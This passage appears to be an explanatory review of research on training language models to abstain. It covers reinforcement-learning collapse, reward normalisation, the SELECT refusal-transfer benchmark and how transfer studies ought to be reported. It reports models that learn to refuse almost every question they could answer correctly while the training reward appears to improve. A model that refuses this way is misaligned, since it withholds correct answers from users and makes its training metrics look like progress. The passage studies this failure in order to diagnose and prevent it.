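
Developers usually add an *anchor* to reinforcement learning, a penalty for drifting away from the original model. It might seem that this would pull a collapsing model back. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that under certain conditions it doesn't. For a single question, the push on the model's tendency to answer is

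$$a(1-a)\,\big[m-\beta\,(v-v_0)\big]$$

where $a$ is the probability of answering, $m$ the average gain from answering, $v$ the log-odds of answering, $v_0$ their original value and $\beta$ the strength of the anchor. The factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies both the reward and the anchor. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so both forces become 250 times weaker.

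On a training curve, a model that only learns to refuse more often can look like it is making steady progress. If answering everything loses an average of 0.3 points per question, a model that gradually stops answering raises its average from −0.3 to zero.

Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering 500 new questions that it could answer fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right, so it had learned only to refuse.

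The hard questions caused the collapse, since the median stayed at 100% when the researchers removed the reward signal from those questions alone. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 to recover. Ordinary training may be less prone to collapse, because the researchers built the mixture so that answering everything would lose points and made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token.

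A common step in the training method can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Many versions subtract the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divide the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group has five replies to one question, four wrong and one "I don't know", the abstention scores 2 after the division and each wrong answer scores −0.5, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. Che and colleagues show that when the model rarely answers, the division makes any penalty act like a penalty of 1. A developer who chose a penalty of 4.5, for a confidence threshold of 82%, would then be training the model towards a threshold of 50%.

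This probably explains an odd result from Zhang, Wang and colleagues. When an abstention and a wrong answer both earned −1, the model trained with TruthRL answered nearly every question. Raising the reward for abstaining to −0.9 sharply reduced the share of questions it answered, and raising it further made little difference. Developers may therefore be unable to make a model only slightly more cautious by adjusting this reward.

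Che and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles accuracy training with a threshold. In training, the model answers every question, so it can't get stuck declining. It also reports its confidence, and its reward is higher the closer that confidence is to the outcome. It abstains only in use, when its confidence falls below the threshold.

### A penalty that suits one subject may not suit another

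With a penalty of 2, a perfect decision-maker would answer in every subject whenever its chance of being right was above 67%. The collapse results suggest that training may not produce this consistency, but that is an inference, since none of these studies tuned a penalty on one subject and tested it on another.

Suppose a model gets 80% of trivia questions right and 40% of tenancy-law questions. Answering every question would break even with a wrong-answer penalty of 4 points for trivia and 0.67 for tenancy law. With a penalty of 2, training on trivia alone would push the model towards answering everything. If it then answered every tenancy-law question too, it would lose an average of 0.8 points per question.

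Training on tenancy law alone would have the opposite effect, and the model might then decline trivia questions when it knows the answers. Mixing the two subjects equally wouldn't necessarily help. The average success rate would be 60%, which makes the break-even penalty 1.5, so a penalty of 2 could make the model decline questions on both subjects.

Some earlier results fit this pattern. After R-Tuning on ParaRel, where it got about half the questions right, the model declined a large share of the TriviaQA questions it had previously answered correctly. But R-Tuning trains a model to copy prepared replies and has no penalty to tune, so this result supports the inference only loosely. Bottman and Oblomkov advise developers to measure the success rate of the model they are training. If the inference is right, developers should also measure it separately for each subject.

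### From forbidden topics to missing knowledge

A transfer test needs a principled way to choose questions that are near to or far from the training questions. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) offers one in SELECT, a benchmark built on 394 harmless concepts from a knowledge graph, a database that records, for example, that the Nile is a river and a river is a body of water. The researchers make a model refuse questions about one concept, such as rivers. The model should then also refuse questions about the Nile, but answer questions about oceans (a sibling) and bodies of water in general (a parent).

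*Generalisation* is the share of questions about subtypes that the model refuses, and *specificity* is the share of questions about sibling and parent concepts that it answers. Across models and techniques, refusals were about 19% lower for subtypes than for the concept itself. The table shows averages for the four open models on which the researchers tried every technique. The last column adds the two rates and subtracts 100, so a model that refuses at random scores zero.

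| Technique | Generalisation | Specificity | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 54% | 79% | 33 |
| Instruction with worked examples | 72% | 67% | 39 |
| Activation steering | 61% | 86% | 47 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79% | 69% | 49 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 46% | 85% | 31 |

Vasisht and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning has the best trade-off, partly because its two rates have the smallest average gap, 10 points, when compared model by model. Instruction with worked examples looks closer in the table only because large gaps in opposite directions cancel out. A small gap alone doesn't show good judgement, since a coin toss would score 50% on both rates and have no gap. By the table's last column, fine-tuning and activation steering are about equal. The fine-tuned models had also seen examples about subtypes in training, so some of their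 generalisation may not be transfer.

SELECT tests whether a model can learn that a topic is forbidden. Gaps in knowledge, however, occur within every topic. A model may know a lot about the Nile and very little about the Nore. To adapt the design, a tester would first ask the model each question several times, before any refusal training, to see which it can answer. The tester would then train it to decline the river questions it gets wrong, and compare its responses to known and unknown questions about rivers, a sibling topic such as lakes, and a distant one such as tenancy law.

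Three invented models show what the results could reveal. Each figure is the share of questions declined.

| Model | Rivers, unknown | Rivers, known | Lakes, unknown | Lakes, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| C | 80% | 10% | 75% | 12% |

Model A has learned to refuse questions about rivers, model B has learned to refuse more often whatever the question, and model C has learned to judge what it knows. If a tester reported only the results for questions about lakes that the models can't answer, model B would look best.

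### What a transfer test should report

For each new subject, a study should give the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions before and after training, so that readers can calculate the score under any penalty for wrong answers. It should separate questions that have no answer from those the model can't answer, and report how many questions the trained model declined that it had answered correctly before training.

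The study should also compare the trained model with its starting model when both answer the same share of questions, using a strong confidence estimator such as semantic entropy, and report how much of any difference comes from better answers and how much from better abstention. It should report the share of declined questions that the starting model got wrong alongside that model's overall error rate, which is the share that random declining would achieve. Making the trained model answer the questions it declined would show whether it has lost knowledge or only declines more often.

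The study should state where each threshold came from, because a threshold fitted to marked answers from the new subject gives a method an advantage it wouldn't have with unexpected questions. It should repeat the training several times, because runs that differ only in their random seed can end at opposite extremes. It should also ask each question in several wordings, because a model can decline the right share of questions in a new subject but decline different ones each time the wording changes.
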